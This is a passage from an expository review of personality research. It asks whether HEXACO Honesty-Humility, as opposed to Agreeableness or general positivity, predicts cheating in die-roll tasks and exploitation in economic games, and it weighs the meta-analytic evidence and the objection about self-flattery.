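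| Big Five Extraversion | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Big Five Neuroticism | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| Big Five Openness | 0.80 | 0.79 |

HEXACO Agreeableness had almost no relationship with cheating. Its odds ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.82 to 1.01) on its own and 1.09 after controlling for Honesty-Humility. If anything, patient people cheated slightly more than impatient people with the same Honesty-Humility score, but the interval for the second ratio also includes 1.

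Big Five Agreeableness is a more serious alternative explanation, because it often includes some honesty. On its own, it predicted less cheating, with an odds ratio of 0.75 (0.62 to 0.89). When Heck and colleagues added Honesty-Humility and the other Big Five traits, the odds ratio for Agreeableness moved to 0.97 (0.78 to 1.21), while the one for Honesty-Humility stayed at 0.54. The result was much the same with only Agreeableness and Honesty-Humility in the model, so the other four traits were not responsible for it. Measurement error is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two traits.

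This comparison is weaker than the main finding. Only five of the studies measured the Big Five, all with the same short questionnaire, which leaves 1,650 responses. Heck and colleagues count an odds ratio of 0.80 as a small effect, and the interval for Agreeableness extends slightly past 0.80, so Agreeableness might still add a little. Their simulations suggest that even 3,200 responses would give moderately clear evidence of a small effect only about three-quarters of the time.

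The results for the other traits are evidence against general positivity as an explanation. Extraverts did not cheat less than introverts. Conscientious people cheated slightly less, but that difference mostly disappeared once the model included Honesty-Humility. Only Big Five Openness seemed to improve predictions beyond Honesty-Humility, and the evidence for this was slight. It is hard to see how a single factor behind all the desirable traits could produce a strong effect for one of them and almost none for the rest. The results also count against the idea that Honesty-Humility scores only reflect flattering self-descriptions, because such scores would not be linked to lies that nobody can detect.

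Hilbig and colleagues then tested Agreeableness more thoroughly, using six Big Five scales and giving participants two chances to cheat for money, about five weeks apart. They registered their hypotheses before analysing the data, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

Several of the six scales predicted dishonesty, but others did not. Hilbig and colleagues connect this with the "jingle fallacy", the mistake of assuming that two scales measure the same thing because they share a name. None of the six improved the prediction once the model included Honesty-Humility, but adding Honesty-Humility improved the prediction from each of them. This largely answers the objection that Heck and colleagues had used a poor Agreeableness scale.

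The milder view that honesty is a partly independent component of a very broad Agreeableness could still be right, but anyone who holds it would need a separate honesty score to predict cheating well.

The same study measured the dark tetrad (the Dark Triad plus sadism). These traits were consistently associated with more dishonesty, but almost entirely because of what they have in common, called the dark factor, or D. Heck and colleagues cite a correlation of about .80 between D and Honesty-Humility after correction for measurement error, and leave open whether Honesty-Humility predicts cheating beyond D. So cheating tasks separate Honesty-Humility from Agreeableness much better than they separate it from D.

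Neither impression-management scales nor other lie scales predicted dishonesty. Self-control did not predict it either, which is more surprising because cheating might seem like a failure to resist temptation, but it fits an earlier result from Heck and colleagues. Lee and Ashton had suggested that people low in both Honesty-Humility and Conscientiousness would be especially likely to break rules, because they are both exploitative and impulsive. Heck and colleagues found evidence against this combination having any special effect on cheating. They also found no evidence that anxious people low in Honesty-Humility are too afraid to lie, perhaps because the task gives them little to fear.

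### Whether the same people keep cheating

A trait can predict cheating well only if people who cheat on one occasion tend to cheat on others. Psychologists have long doubted that they do, because earlier research found that people who were dishonest in one situation were often honest in another.

Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2025), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, argued that such studies compared situations that were too different. Thielmann and colleagues measured dishonesty three times, up to three years apart, in situations with the same basic structure, where participants could gain by lying and the lie could not be traced to them. The tasks varied, as did the size and kind of reward. For instance, some participants could lie to earn money and others to avoid tedious work.

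Repetition helps separate liars from lucky people. If the chance of winning is one in four, an honest person has a 1 in 64 chance of winning three times in a row, so three claims in a row are much more suspicious than one. Thielmann and her co-authors developed a statistical model to estimate how consistently people cheated while allowing for luck. They found strong consistency in most comparisons. Both Honesty-Humility and D were related to whether people cheated and how consistently they did so.

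This supports the idea that dishonesty is a stable disposition, at least when the situations are similar. It is much weaker evidence that someone who lies about a die roll also lies to their spouse. In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025), Thielmann herself urges caution about generalising from one situation to another. The study is also not fully independent of the comparison with six Agreeableness scales. The two papers share three authors and both report exactly 1,916 participants, so they probably draw on the same people.

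### Lies that benefit someone else

In most cheating tasks, lying gets participants money they haven't earned, so the honest choice is also the unselfish one. This makes it impossible to tell from these tasks whether people high in Honesty-Humility object to lying or only to enriching themselves. Lee and Ashton describe the trait as more about objecting to enriching oneself than to lying.

In two studies, *Cheating to benefit others?* (Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues, 2023) varied who received the money from cheating. In the first study, 775 people in Germany tossed a coin twice and reported whether their chosen side had come up both times. A "yes" earned €5 for the participant, another participant, or a children's charity, depending on the participant's randomly assigned group. In the second, 737 people in the UK thought of a number from 1 to 8, saw a random number on the screen, and said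 whether the two matched. A "yes" earned £4 for the participant, a stranger with an average income, or a stranger below the poverty level.

They expected the link with Honesty-Humility to weaken from the first group to the third. People high in the trait would feel some obligation to help a needy person, and people low in it would have little reason to lie for no gain.

| Who received the money | Germany: prepared to lie | Germany: odds ratio | UK: prepared to lie | UK: odds ratio |
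|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 36% | 0.77 | 47% | 0.64 |
| Someone not in need | 31% | 0.65 | 31% | 0.67 |
| A charity or a poor person | 31% | 0.92 | 39% | 0.59 |

In the German study, the link almost disappeared when the money went to charity, but the intervals were wide and the differences between the groups could easily have been due to chance. In the British study, the link was just as strong when a poor stranger benefited. The British study deserves more weight because Thielmann and her co-authors registered it in advance, whereas in Germany they first relied on 266 people and then added 509 more because the sample was too small. A charity also differs from an individual stranger in ways other than need, and the British design removed those differences.

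The results leave open whether the beneficiary matters. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was close to 1 in both studies (1.3 and 0.57), so the data hardly favoured either the expected weakening or its absence. Earlier work by Klein and colleagues had found a weaker correlation when only another participant benefited (−.16) than when the liar did (−.35). *Engel und Dämonen auf dem Boden der Tatsachen*, the German Research Foundation (DFG) summary of the group's wider project, also mentions lies that helped needy people as the only exception to an otherwise consistent link.

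Still, in both countries, people low in Honesty-Humility were more likely to lie for strangers, although they gained nothing from it. A trait that was only about personal greed would not predict this. Low scorers may find lying easier in general, or high scorers may object to taking money from the researchers who pay the bonus, even when it goes to a poor stranger.

The second explanation would fit what happens when nobody loses money. Paul, Lee and Ashton asked people to comment on another person's essay, either to the writer or only to the experimenter. People high in Honesty-Humility were kinder when the writer would read their comments, so they were probably telling white lies. A *Close replication of Paul, Lee, and Ashton (2022)*, with 324 participants and a poorly written essay, again found more of these lies among people high in Honesty-Humility, and also among those high in Agreeableness.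 Neither effect remained when both traits were in one model. In the original study, only Agreeableness remained significant when the model included all six traits. Honesty-Humility therefore doesn't make people more truthful when it comes to white lies, and its effect on them is hard to separate from that of Agreeableness.

People high in the trait also sometimes misreport a die roll. In *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness*, a low report left the participant with little money, and a four gave both people the same amount. Higher Honesty-Humility went with lower reports overall, but the tenth of participants with the highest scores reported slightly too many fours. They also failed to report an estimated 48% of the ones and 46% of the twos they would be expected to roll. Some of them apparently thought a fair outcome justified lying, though the excess of fours was small enough that it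 could almost be chance. In an earlier study in the same paper, high scorers instead under-reported the roll that would have earned them the most.

In other experiments, two people can cheat together. Ścigala, Schild and colleagues, in *Who deals with the devil?*, paired participants with either a fully honest or a fully dishonest partner. Participants cheated more with dishonest partners, but those higher in Honesty-Humility cheated less with either kind of partner. So even honest people can behave worse with a dishonest partner, while still differing from dishonest people.

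### Whether the prediction is circular

An obvious objection is that the questionnaire already covers cheating. One item is about whether the respondent would steal a million dollars if they could never get caught, and another is about whether they would be tempted to use counterfeit money. It would not be surprising if people who admit they would steal also lied for €5.

Heck and colleagues accept that the questionnaire's content is close to the paid behaviour but reply that the link between the two still needs testing. The reply has some merit, because people might have little idea how they would act, or might not admit it, and then even very direct questions would predict nothing.

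Comparing the separate facets gives a stronger reply. Only the Fairness facet has questions about theft and fraud, so if those questions explained the whole effect, the other three facets should predict cheating much less well.

| Facet | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio with the other three facets |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Fairness | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Greed Avoidance | 0.67 | 0.84 |
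| Modesty | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Modesty predicted cheating about as well as Fairness did, even though its items concern whether one deserves more respect than other people, not lying or stealing. Greed Avoidance predicted it almost as well. Overlapping questions don't easily explain these results. The results also support grouping the four facets into one trait, since people who feel entitled tend to be more willing to lie for money, in their behaviour as well as in their self-descriptions.

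Each facet has only two or three items, so measurement error alone could produce gains like those in the second column. This weakens the support for Heck and colleagues' tentative view that each facet contributes something of its own.

A narrower version of the objection is that the Greed Avoidance facet might measure how attractive the prize is to someone rather than how honest they are, since people who care little about money have less reason to lie for it. The British study of lies for strangers is evidence against this being the full explanation, because Honesty-Humility predicted lying even when the participant received nothing.

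A desire to be consistent might also explain the link between Honesty-Humility scores and cheating. A participant who has just described herself as honest may feel some pressure to act honestly ten minutes later, so the questionnaire would cause the behaviour it seems to predict. Half of the 16 studies guarded against this by waiting at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the task, and sometimes about half a year. If consistency explained the link, it should be weaker in those studies. If anything, it was slightly stronger, and the data were 18 times more probable if the delay did not weaken the link than if it did.

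The questionnaire items resemble the cheating task, which gives Honesty-Humility an advantage over Agreeableness that no delay between questionnaire and task can remove. If the task were to stay calm during an argument, a questionnaire about temper would probably predict behavior better than Honesty-Humility. The comparison shows that patience and forgiveness predict almost nothing about who will cheat, but it cannot show that Honesty-Humility is the more important trait in general.

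### Results from outside the network

Most of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers who often work together. Thirteen of the 16 studies in the pooled analysis, which supplied about 86% of the responses, involved at least one of its four authors. The group also produced the comparison with six Agreeableness scales, the study of repeated cheating and the two studies of lies for others. Heck and colleagues reduced the risk of bias by including unpublished studies and making their data and code public, and the later studies had preregistered hypotheses. But researchers who share methods, recruitment panels and expectations can also share mistakes, so results from other laboratories matter a great deal.

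Several of these experiments agree with the main finding. Heck and colleagues mention an experiment by Hershfield, Cohen and Thompson in which people low in Honesty-Humility cheated more on an anagram task. They also cite a study by Kleinlogel, Dietz and Antonakis, but had to leave it out of the pooled analysis because its task, which used repeated die rolls, did not have a yes-or-no answer.

*Predictors of Bribe-Taking* describes an experiment somewhat closer to corruption at work. Participants classified objects by shape and colour while earning money for a charity, and they could take bribes for themselves. Those higher in Honesty-Humility earned less for themselves (a correlation of −.25) and took a smaller proportion of the bribes (−.15). None of the other five HEXACO traits was significantly related to what people earned. The die-roll studies found the same pattern, but in this task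 the researchers could see every dishonest choice.

In another experiment, *Personality in Gneezy's cheap talk game* (2016), 143 students could deceive another player by sending a false message. Honesty-Humility had no significant correlation with deception overall, but it predicted deception more strongly among extraverts, as the researchers had expected. A sample of 143 is very small for detecting that kind of interaction, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Heck and colleagues had left open whether the link between Honesty-Humility and dishonesty is as robust in tasks other than coin tosses and die rolls.

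Studies from other laboratories therefore support a link between Honesty-Humility and cheating, but the size of that link is uncertain when the task changes. They provide less evidence on how Honesty-Humility compares with Big Five Agreeableness. Each of the five pooled studies that measured the Big Five involved at least one of the same four researchers, and three of those researchers carried out the later test with six scales.

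## Exploitation and cooperation in economic games

Cheating tasks favour Honesty-Humility over Agreeableness because the Honesty-Humility questionnaire covers much the same behaviour. Economic games give a fairer comparison. In these short experiments, two or more people make decisions that affect how much money each receives. Some games test whether a player will take advantage of someone, which Honesty-Humility should predict, and others test how a player responds to unfair treatment, which Agreeableness should predict. Players can also profit without lying, so the games can show whether Honesty-Humility predicts anything beyond lying for money.

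### How the games work

The dictator game is the simplest of these games. One player, the dictator, receives money, say €10, and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who must accept the decision. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything, and up to half of participants do. About a quarter split the money equally, and the average gift is between 20% and 30%, according to figures that Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2016) cite in *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*.

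In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split €10 with a responder, perhaps keeping €8 for himself and giving her €2. If she accepts, both get those amounts, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. Refusing costs her €2 and him €8, so she can punish him by refusing. He therefore has a selfish reason to make a decent offer, unlike the dictator.

In the trust game, the first player (the trustor) can send money to the second (the trustee), and the experimenter multiplies the amount sent. If the trustor sends €10 and the experimenter triples it, the trustee receives €30 and can return any amount, including nothing, so the trustor risks being exploited.

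In the prisoner's dilemma, both players face the same choice. Suppose each has €10 and must either keep it or transfer it to the other player, without knowing what the other will do. The experimenter doubles every transfer. If both transfer, each ends up with €20, and if both keep their money, each has €10. If only one transfers, that player has nothing and the other has €30. Keeping the money, which researchers call defecting, leaves a player €10 better off whatever the other does, but if both defect, each ends up with half as much as if both cooperate.

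The public goods game extends this to a group. Four players with €10 each decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. A player gets back only 50 cents for each euro she contributes. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with €20. If one player contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, she ends up with €25 and they end up with €15 each. In a related game, the commons dilemma, players take from a shared stock that partly regrows. Researchers call the last three games social dilemmas.

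### Active and reactive cooperation

Ashton and Lee distinguish two kinds of cooperation. Active cooperation means not exploiting someone despite having the chance, and it should depend on the HEXACO trait Honesty-Humility. Reactive cooperation means not retaliating after being treated badly, and it should depend on HEXACO Agreeableness.

The dictator game involves only active cooperation. The stranger has done nothing before the dictator decides and can do nothing afterwards, so the dictator has nothing to forgive and need not fear retaliation. The responder's choice in the ultimatum game involves only reactive cooperation, because she cannot enrich herself at the proposer's expense and can only accept his offer or punish him for it. Honesty-Humility should therefore predict what dictators do but not what responders do, while HEXACO Agreeableness should show the opposite pattern. This result,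 called a double dissociation, would be hard to explain if the two traits were one. Big Five Agreeableness, which mixes both kinds of cooperation, should predict behaviour moderately well in every game.

Single experiments had already found both parts of this pattern. Zhao and colleagues describe several earlier studies, including one from 2013 by Hilbig and others, in which Honesty-Humility predicted fairer allocations in dictator games and HEXACO Agreeableness did not. In the 2013 study and a later one, people higher in HEXACO Agreeableness accepted more unfair offers in ultimatum games.

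Zhao and colleagues also cite a study by Peysakhovich and others that used no personality questionnaire. People who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, but their cooperation was unrelated to how readily they paid to punish other players. The two kinds of behaviour therefore seem to vary separately, but this doesn't show that Honesty-Humility explains cooperation and HEXACO Agreeableness explains punishment.

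### The 2020 meta-analysis

Thielmann and colleagues ran a much larger test, combining 770 studies that related 51 personality traits to behaviour in the games described above. The studies covered about 152,000 participants in 46 countries. More than half of the correlations were unpublished when collected, which reduces the risk that the analysis included only striking results. The analysis also relies less on a single network of researchers than the cheating research, which came mostly from one. Thielmann belongs to that network, but nearly 200 authors supplied data that they had not fully reported.

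The table shows the average correlation of each trait with cooperative behaviour. For responders, this means accepting the offer.

| Role | What the player can do | Honesty-Humility | HEXACO Agreeableness | Big Five Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Exploit freely | .26 | .11 | .16 |
| Trustee | Exploit, or repay trust | .22 | .11 | .13 |
| Player in a social dilemma | Exploit, at the risk of being exploited | .18 | .08 | .07 |
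| Trustor | Risk being exploited | .11 | .09 | .09 |
| Proposer in the ultimatum game | Exploit, at the risk of refusal | .09 | .06 | .08 |
| Responder in the ultimatum game | Accept or punish | .02 | .12 | .07 |

Honesty-Humility behaved as predicted. It was most strongly related to behaviour where players could exploit someone without consequences, less so where the other player could hit back, and not at all where exploitation was impossible. The type of game accounted for 71% of the variation in these correlations from study to study. (This is variation in how well the trait predicts behaviour, and it does not mean that anything explains 71% of the behaviour itself.)

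The prediction for HEXACO Agreeableness was not supported. Its correlation was highest among responders (.12), and no other trait in the analysis had a higher correlation in that role, but it was nearly as high (.11) among dictators, who have nothing to forgive. The type of game explained none of the variation in its correlations. The meta-analysis therefore supports half of the double dissociation. Honesty-Humility is specific to situations where exploitation is possible, but HEXACO Agreeableness doesn't appear to be specific to situations where retaliation is possible.

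Forgivingness, a narrower trait, fits the theory less well. It should matter most for responders, but it correlated .09 with responders' behaviour and .16 with dictators', perhaps because forgiving people are kinder in general.

The games may also have tested reactive cooperation badly. Thielmann and colleagues could not separate responders who received unfair offers from those who received fair ones, and a fair offer gives nobody a reason to retaliate. Even the response to an unfair offer is ambiguous. A greedy responder will accept €2 because it is better than nothing, and a forgiving one might accept it for the same reason. These problems probably explain why no trait predicted responders' behaviour well.

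Repeated games are closer to what Ashton and Lee had in mind, because a player who has been cheated in one round meets the same partner in the next. In social dilemmas, HEXACO Agreeableness predicted cooperation better when people played repeatedly and learned what the others had done. However, only four samples had measured it in repeated games, and it was the only one of nine traits to show the expected difference. If nine independent tests use the usual 5% threshold, at least one will be significant by chance about 37% of the time, so this result justifies running more repeated games but is not yet good evidence for the theory.

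### How large the correlations are

Even in the dictator game, Honesty-Humility shares only about 7% of its variation with the amount people give. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 58% of people with above-average Honesty-Humility would be above-average givers, compared with 42% of those below average. Thielmann and colleagues corrected the correlations in the table for random error in the questionnaires, which makes them slightly higher than the raw ones. Averaged over all the games, the correlation for Honesty-Humility is .20 with the correction and .17 without it.

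A single decision about a few euros is a poor measure of how someone usually behaves. People's choices in one game correlate only about .40 with their choices in another. A questionnaire can't be expected to predict a single choice much better than the person's other choices do, but traits should predict the average of many decisions better than they predict one.

### Allowing for the overlap between the traits

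Separate correlations do not show that two traits have independent effects. Honesty-Humility and HEXACO Agreeableness correlate .37 in the long form of the questionnaire, so patient people may give more as dictators only because they also tend to be more honest. The meta-analysis contains no regressions that would separate them, but its averages can go into the earlier formula for two predictors. For HEXACO Agreeableness in the dictator game, the weight is

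$$\beta_A = \frac{.11 - (.26)(.37)}{1 - .37^2} \approx .02$$

The same calculation for every role gives the following weights.

| Role | Honesty-Humility | HEXACO Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | .25 | .02 |
| Trustee | .21 | .03 |
| Player in a social dilemma | .17 | .02 |
| Trustor | .09 | .06 |
| Proposer in the ultimatum game | .08 | .03 |
| Responder in the ultimatum game | −.03 | .13 |

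The missing half of the double dissociation appears when we compare people with the same level of Honesty-Humility. Among them, patience and forgiveness would hardly matter for dictators but would still matter a little for responders. Thielmann and colleagues expected the traits to separate more clearly once their overlap was accounted for, and these figures suggest they were right.

This calculation is rough because it combines averages from different samples and takes the overlap from another source. With the correlation of .26 from the 60-item questionnaire, the weights for HEXACO Agreeableness are .12 for responders and between .04 and .07 for everyone else, which is a weaker contrast. A proper test would need the original data, but the similar correlations across the row for HEXACO Agreeableness are weaker evidence against the theory than they first seem.

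Big Five Agreeableness correlates at .16 with giving in the dictator game. Controlling for Honesty-Humility reduces this to about .06, if the two traits correlate at .41, as Ashton and Lee found among students who took a short Big Five questionnaire. The remaining correlation is small, but Agreeableness added nothing beyond Honesty-Humility in the cheating experiments.

The correlation between Agreeableness and cooperation also depends on the questionnaire. Across all the games, Big Five Agreeableness correlated .21 with cooperation when researchers used the Big Five Aspect Scales, which measure both Compassion and Politeness, but only .08 to .12 when they used other questionnaires. The correlation for Honesty-Humility was .20. A broad Agreeableness scale with the right items can therefore predict cooperation, on average, about as well as Honesty-Humility does, which is what the milder version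 of the Agreeableness account predicts.

### General positivity in the games

The average correlations for the other broad traits are hard to reconcile with a general factor of social effectiveness. Extraversion, Conscientiousness and Neuroticism all correlated .00 with cooperation, each in more than 22,000 people. Openness to Experience was the one partial exception, at .07. Self-esteem was also unrelated to cooperation. Emotional intelligence, which some researchers think the general factor really measures, correlated .06, but with only 533 participants this could easily be chance.

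The other version of the positivity account treats Honesty-Humility scores as flattering self-descriptions. In some studies, players only said what they would do with imaginary money. People who exaggerate their virtues on a questionnaire can do so again in these games without giving up any money, which should raise the correlation between their scores and their choices. For narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, the correlations were stronger when the money was imaginary. For Honesty-Humility, there was no sign of a difference between the 36 samples with imaginary money and the 45 with real money. Self-flattery may still affect Honesty-Humility scores, but it doesn't seem to produce their link with cooperation.

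### Temptation and fear

A player may defect in a prisoner's dilemma out of greed, because she will get extra money if the other player cooperates, or out of fear, because she may be left with nothing if the other player defects. Her choice in the ordinary game does not show which motive she had. If people high in Honesty-Humility cooperate mainly because they expect others to be honest too, the trait would look more like trust than like a reluctance to exploit anyone.

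Hilbig, Kieslich and colleagues (2018), in *Lead us (not) into temptation*, separated the two motives by changing the order of the payoffs, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into either a stag hunt or a game of chicken. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The payoffs below are invented and show what one player receives in euros.

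| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate ($R$) | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Only the other player defects ($S$) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only this player defects ($T$) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Both defect ($P$) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A game involves temptation when $T$ is greater than $R$, because defecting then pays more against someone who cooperates. It involves fear when $P$ is greater than $S$, because cooperating then pays less against someone who defects. The prisoner's dilemma has both. In the stag hunt, a player whose partner cooperates earns €5 by cooperating and only €3 by defecting, so fear is the only reason to defect. In chicken, a player whose partner defects earns €1 by cooperating and nothing by defecting, so temptation is the only reason to defect.

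Hilbig and colleagues reanalysed existing data and ran a new experiment. They found that Honesty-Humility predicted cooperation in games where temptation could lead people to defect, but not in games where fear was the only reason to defect.

The second result shows that optimism about others cannot be the main reason people high in Honesty-Humility cooperate more. Cooperation in a stag hunt depends on what a player expects the other to do. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worthwhile if the other player is more than one-third likely to cooperate, so more optimistic people should have cooperated more in the stag hunt as well. Some optimism may be involved in other games, since the trait correlates .11 with sending money as a trustor.

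The meta-analysis supports the same conclusion by another route. Prisoner's dilemmas differ in how strongly the players' interests conflict, which researchers summarise as

$$K = \frac{R - P}{T - S}$$

For the payoffs above, $K$ is (3 − 1)/(5 − 0), or 0.4, which is also the average in the studies that Thielmann and colleagues collected. If mutual cooperation paid €4 instead of €3, $K$ would rise to 0.6, and defecting against a cooperator would earn only €1 more than cooperating. Honesty-Humility predicted cooperation better when $K$ was low and exploitation was therefore more tempting. Big Five Agreeableness did too, so this pattern doesn't distinguish the two traits.

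Machiavellianism and competitiveness, by contrast, predicted defection better when $K$ was high and there was little to gain from defecting. A person who is indifferent to others would have no particular reason to defect in such games, but a person who enjoys coming out ahead or wants to do harm would. This pattern fits the view that the dark factor includes spite as well as low Honesty-Humility, although neither Machiavellianism nor competitiveness is a measure of the dark factor itself.

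### Giving that costs nothing

In the dictator game, whatever a player gives her partner comes out of her own payment. A player who gives a lot may be unwilling to exploit people or may just enjoy making them better off. Zhao and colleagues compared this game with a generosity game, in which the player's own payment is fixed and she chooses only how much her partner gets, so she gains nothing by giving less. Their two studies had 560 participants in total and also varied whether the partner had helped the player earlier.

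People gave more when it cost them nothing, and still more when their partner had helped them. Men were more generous than women when giving was free, but women divided money more equally overall.

Honesty-Humility predicted how much people gave in the dictator game but not in the generosity game, where giving was free. People who scored higher on traits related to irritability and anger gave less in the generosity game, but no less as dictators. This double dissociation differs somewhat from the one Ashton and Lee predicted, because irritable people were less generous even without provocation.

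These results suggest that Honesty-Humility is restraint in what people take for themselves, and has less to do with wanting others to prosper. The manager who returns an overpayment but snaps at her staff might split €10 fairly yet begrudge a colleague a bonus paid from someone else's budget.

The lack of a link between Honesty-Humility and giving in the generosity game has another possible explanation. A large minority of players in that game choose equal payments, even though they could give their partner more at no cost to themselves. Some people high in Honesty-Humility may do this because they value equal shares, while others give the maximum, and these tendencies could cancel out in the average.

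Of the two aspects of Big Five Agreeableness, Politeness predicted cooperative behaviour in all the games, but Compassion did not. An earlier study by the same group also found that Politeness, not Compassion, accounted for the link between Agreeableness and fair behaviour in the dictator game. Feeling sorry for people and treating them fairly therefore seem to be separate dispositions, as the HEXACO model implies.

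But the finding also supports keeping honesty inside Agreeableness, because Politeness, an aspect of Big Five Agreeableness, predicted behaviour both where Honesty-Humility did and where it did not. A researcher who wants a single score for cooperativeness might reasonably prefer Politeness. The two HEXACO traits are more useful for predicting when someone will behave badly. A low Honesty-Humility score suggests that they will do so when they can take money, while a low HEXACO Agreeableness score suggests that they will do so when they hold a grudge.

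### Results from other research groups

In the cheating experiments, nobody outside one research network had properly compared Honesty-Humility with Big Five Agreeableness. Jones, Claessens and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Mini-IPIP6 Short-Form Personality Inventory*, partly fill this gap for cooperation. They used data from 979 members of a large New Zealand survey who had played four games online for real money: a dictator game, a trust game, a public goods game and a stag hunt with a group. The questionnaire had only 24 items, four for Honesty-Humility and four for each of the Big Five.

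Jones and colleagues combined behaviour in the four games into one measure of cooperation. Honesty-Humility was the only one of the six traits associated with it, and the association remained after they adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity, education, religiosity and socio-economic status. People high in the trait earned more than others when their partners cooperated and less when their partners defected, so their cooperation was not simply a way to make money.

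It is impressive that four questions were enough, especially with a sample from a general survey rather than a pool of students. The result for Agreeableness is less decisive because four items cannot cover a trait as broad as Big Five Agreeableness, and the meta-analysis shows how much its predictions depend on the items. A combined measure also does not show whether Honesty-Humility predicted cooperation in the stag hunt. The experiment on temptation and fear implies that it should not.

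Honesty can also be measured by what people do instead of with a personality questionnaire. Szekely, Bruner and colleagues did this in *Preferences for honesty can support cooperation*, with 331 participants in Bologna and 319 in Bucharest. The participants first earned money by copying rows of data into a computer. They then played a public goods game in groups of four, without knowing how much the others had earned and therefore how much the others could have given. Later they could lie for money in two tasks, a die roll and a game in which one player sends another a message that may be false. They also described their own honesty.

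All three measures of honesty predicted how much people contributed to the group. The link does not depend on self-descriptions, since people who lied for money in the tasks also tended to contribute less. Szekely and colleagues also measured how much participants cared about other people's payoffs and what they expected others to contribute. Both predicted contributions, but honesty still predicted them when the analysis controlled for both. Kindness and trust apparently don't fully explain why honest people cooperate more.

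The experiment varied the wording of the game while keeping the payoffs identical. Half of the instructions referred to "contributing" or "withholding" income, and the other half to "reporting" or "hiding" it. Honesty predicted contributions only with the second wording, as one would expect if people treat hiding income as a lie and withholding it as a choice. However, the difference between the two wordings was not consistently significant, and the average contribution was the same under both, so it is too early to conclude that the wording matters.

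Szekely and colleagues chose these words because of an odd result in earlier experiments that presented the public goods game as a tax. Participants reported much of their income even when they knew the experimenters would destroy all the tax they paid. Nobody gained from those payments, so concern for other players cannot explain them. A dislike of making false reports could explain them, but participants may also have been following the norm of paying taxes.

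## Tests of whether the trait is only a flattering self-description

The cheating tasks and games record what people did, but the Honesty-Humility scores in nearly all of these studies come from self-reports. Honesty is widely admired, so a high score might only show that someone likes to look good. Researchers who study the trait acknowledged this problem in the outline of a German project that began in 2011, *Examining the validity of dispositional honest-humility concerning socially desirable responding*. They wrote that the scores may reflect only how far people avoid presenting themselves in a bad light, rather than a basic trait.

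### Deliberate and sincere flattery

Job applicants show how easily people can raise their scores. In *Comparing Job Applicants to Non-applicants Using an Item-level Bifactor Model*, Anglim, Morse and colleagues (2017) compared 1,613 job applicants, whose data came from an Australian consultancy, with 1,613 non-applicants of similar age and sex. The applicants filled in the 200-item HEXACO questionnaire as part of a job application, and the non-applicants filled it in for confidential research. The applicants scored 0.86 standard deviations higher in Honesty-Humility, so the average applicant scored above roughly four out of five non-applicants. They were not really more honest, as a follow-up showed. When 260 applicants and 347 non-applicants answered a similar questionnaire purely for research, on average 1.6 years later, the difference between these two groups fell from 0.68 to 0.07.

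Deliberately flattering self-descriptions cannot explain why high scorers cheat less. People who lie on a questionnaire should also be willing to lie about a die roll, so if many high scorers were such people, high scorers would cheat more.

Lying on the questionnaire should hide part of the real link between scores and dishonesty. Imagine 100 honest people who score 4 and 100 dishonest people who would score 3 if they told the truth. If half of the dishonest people claim a 4, the high-scoring group has 150 members, a third of them dishonest. The score still predicts dishonesty, but less well than if everyone answered truthfully. If all the dishonest people claimed a 4, the score would predict nothing. The link would reverse only if they claimed higher scores than the honest people.

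Sincere flattery is harder to rule out. Some people have a rosy view of themselves and believe they are honest, patient, hard-working and good company. They aren't lying on the questionnaire, so there is no reason to expect them to lie about a die roll. They might even cheat less than others, perhaps because contented people care less about €5, or because cheating would spoil their good opinion of themselves. This version of the objection therefore predicts the result that researchers find. Anonymity doesn't remove the problem, because these people aren't trying to impress anyone. Nor does a delay between the questionnaire and the task, because a self-image can last for years.

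If a woman returns a lost wallet because she thinks of herself as honest, the questionnaire has measured something that affects her behaviour, even if her self-image is too generous. The objection that the trait is only a flattering self-description is damaging only if the self-image that matters is a good opinion of herself in general, because questions about honesty would then be no more informative than questions about any other virtue.

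### Other desirable traits

General positivity raises a person's scores on every desirable trait, so if it explained who cheats, every desirable trait should predict cheating. In the data Heck and colleagues pooled, Honesty-Humility was the only HEXACO trait that clearly predicted it.

Job applicants raise the answers that they think look good, so their scores help show which traits are easiest to inflate. In Anglim and colleagues' data, applicants raised HEXACO Agreeableness by 1.06 standard deviations, the most of the six traits, compared with 0.86 for Honesty-Humility, 0.77 for Conscientiousness and 0.73 for Extraversion. Yet HEXACO Agreeableness has almost no relationship with cheating. These results count against the possible objection that the Honesty-Humility scale is the best measure of self-flattery because questions about honesty are more loaded than questions about patience or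 tidiness.

Job applicants raised their scores on the Fairness facet of Honesty-Humility by 0.86 standard deviations and on the Sincerity facet by only 0.50, but the two facets predict cheating about equally well. These increases are an imperfect guide to how flattering an answer feels, because employers may care more about some virtues than people do in private. Even so, the comparison also makes it unlikely that Honesty-Humility predicts cheating only because its questions invite flattering answers.

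Self-reported behaviour distinguishes Honesty-Humility from other traits less clearly than observed behaviour does. Anglim, Lievens and colleagues (2018), in *HEXACO personality predicts counterproductive work behavior and organizational citizenship behavior*, asked the participants in the follow-up how often they had harmed or helped their employer. People high in Honesty-Humility reported less harmful and more helpful behaviour, but so did people high in Extraversion, HEXACO Agreeableness and Conscientiousness. General positivity would produce this pattern, because people who describe their personality favourably would also describe their conduct favourably. Some of the association is surely real, since careless or quarrelsome employees do cause trouble at work. But extraverts, who report behaving better at work, do not cheat less on a die-roll task, which is a good reason to trust the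 paid tasks more than self-reported misconduct.

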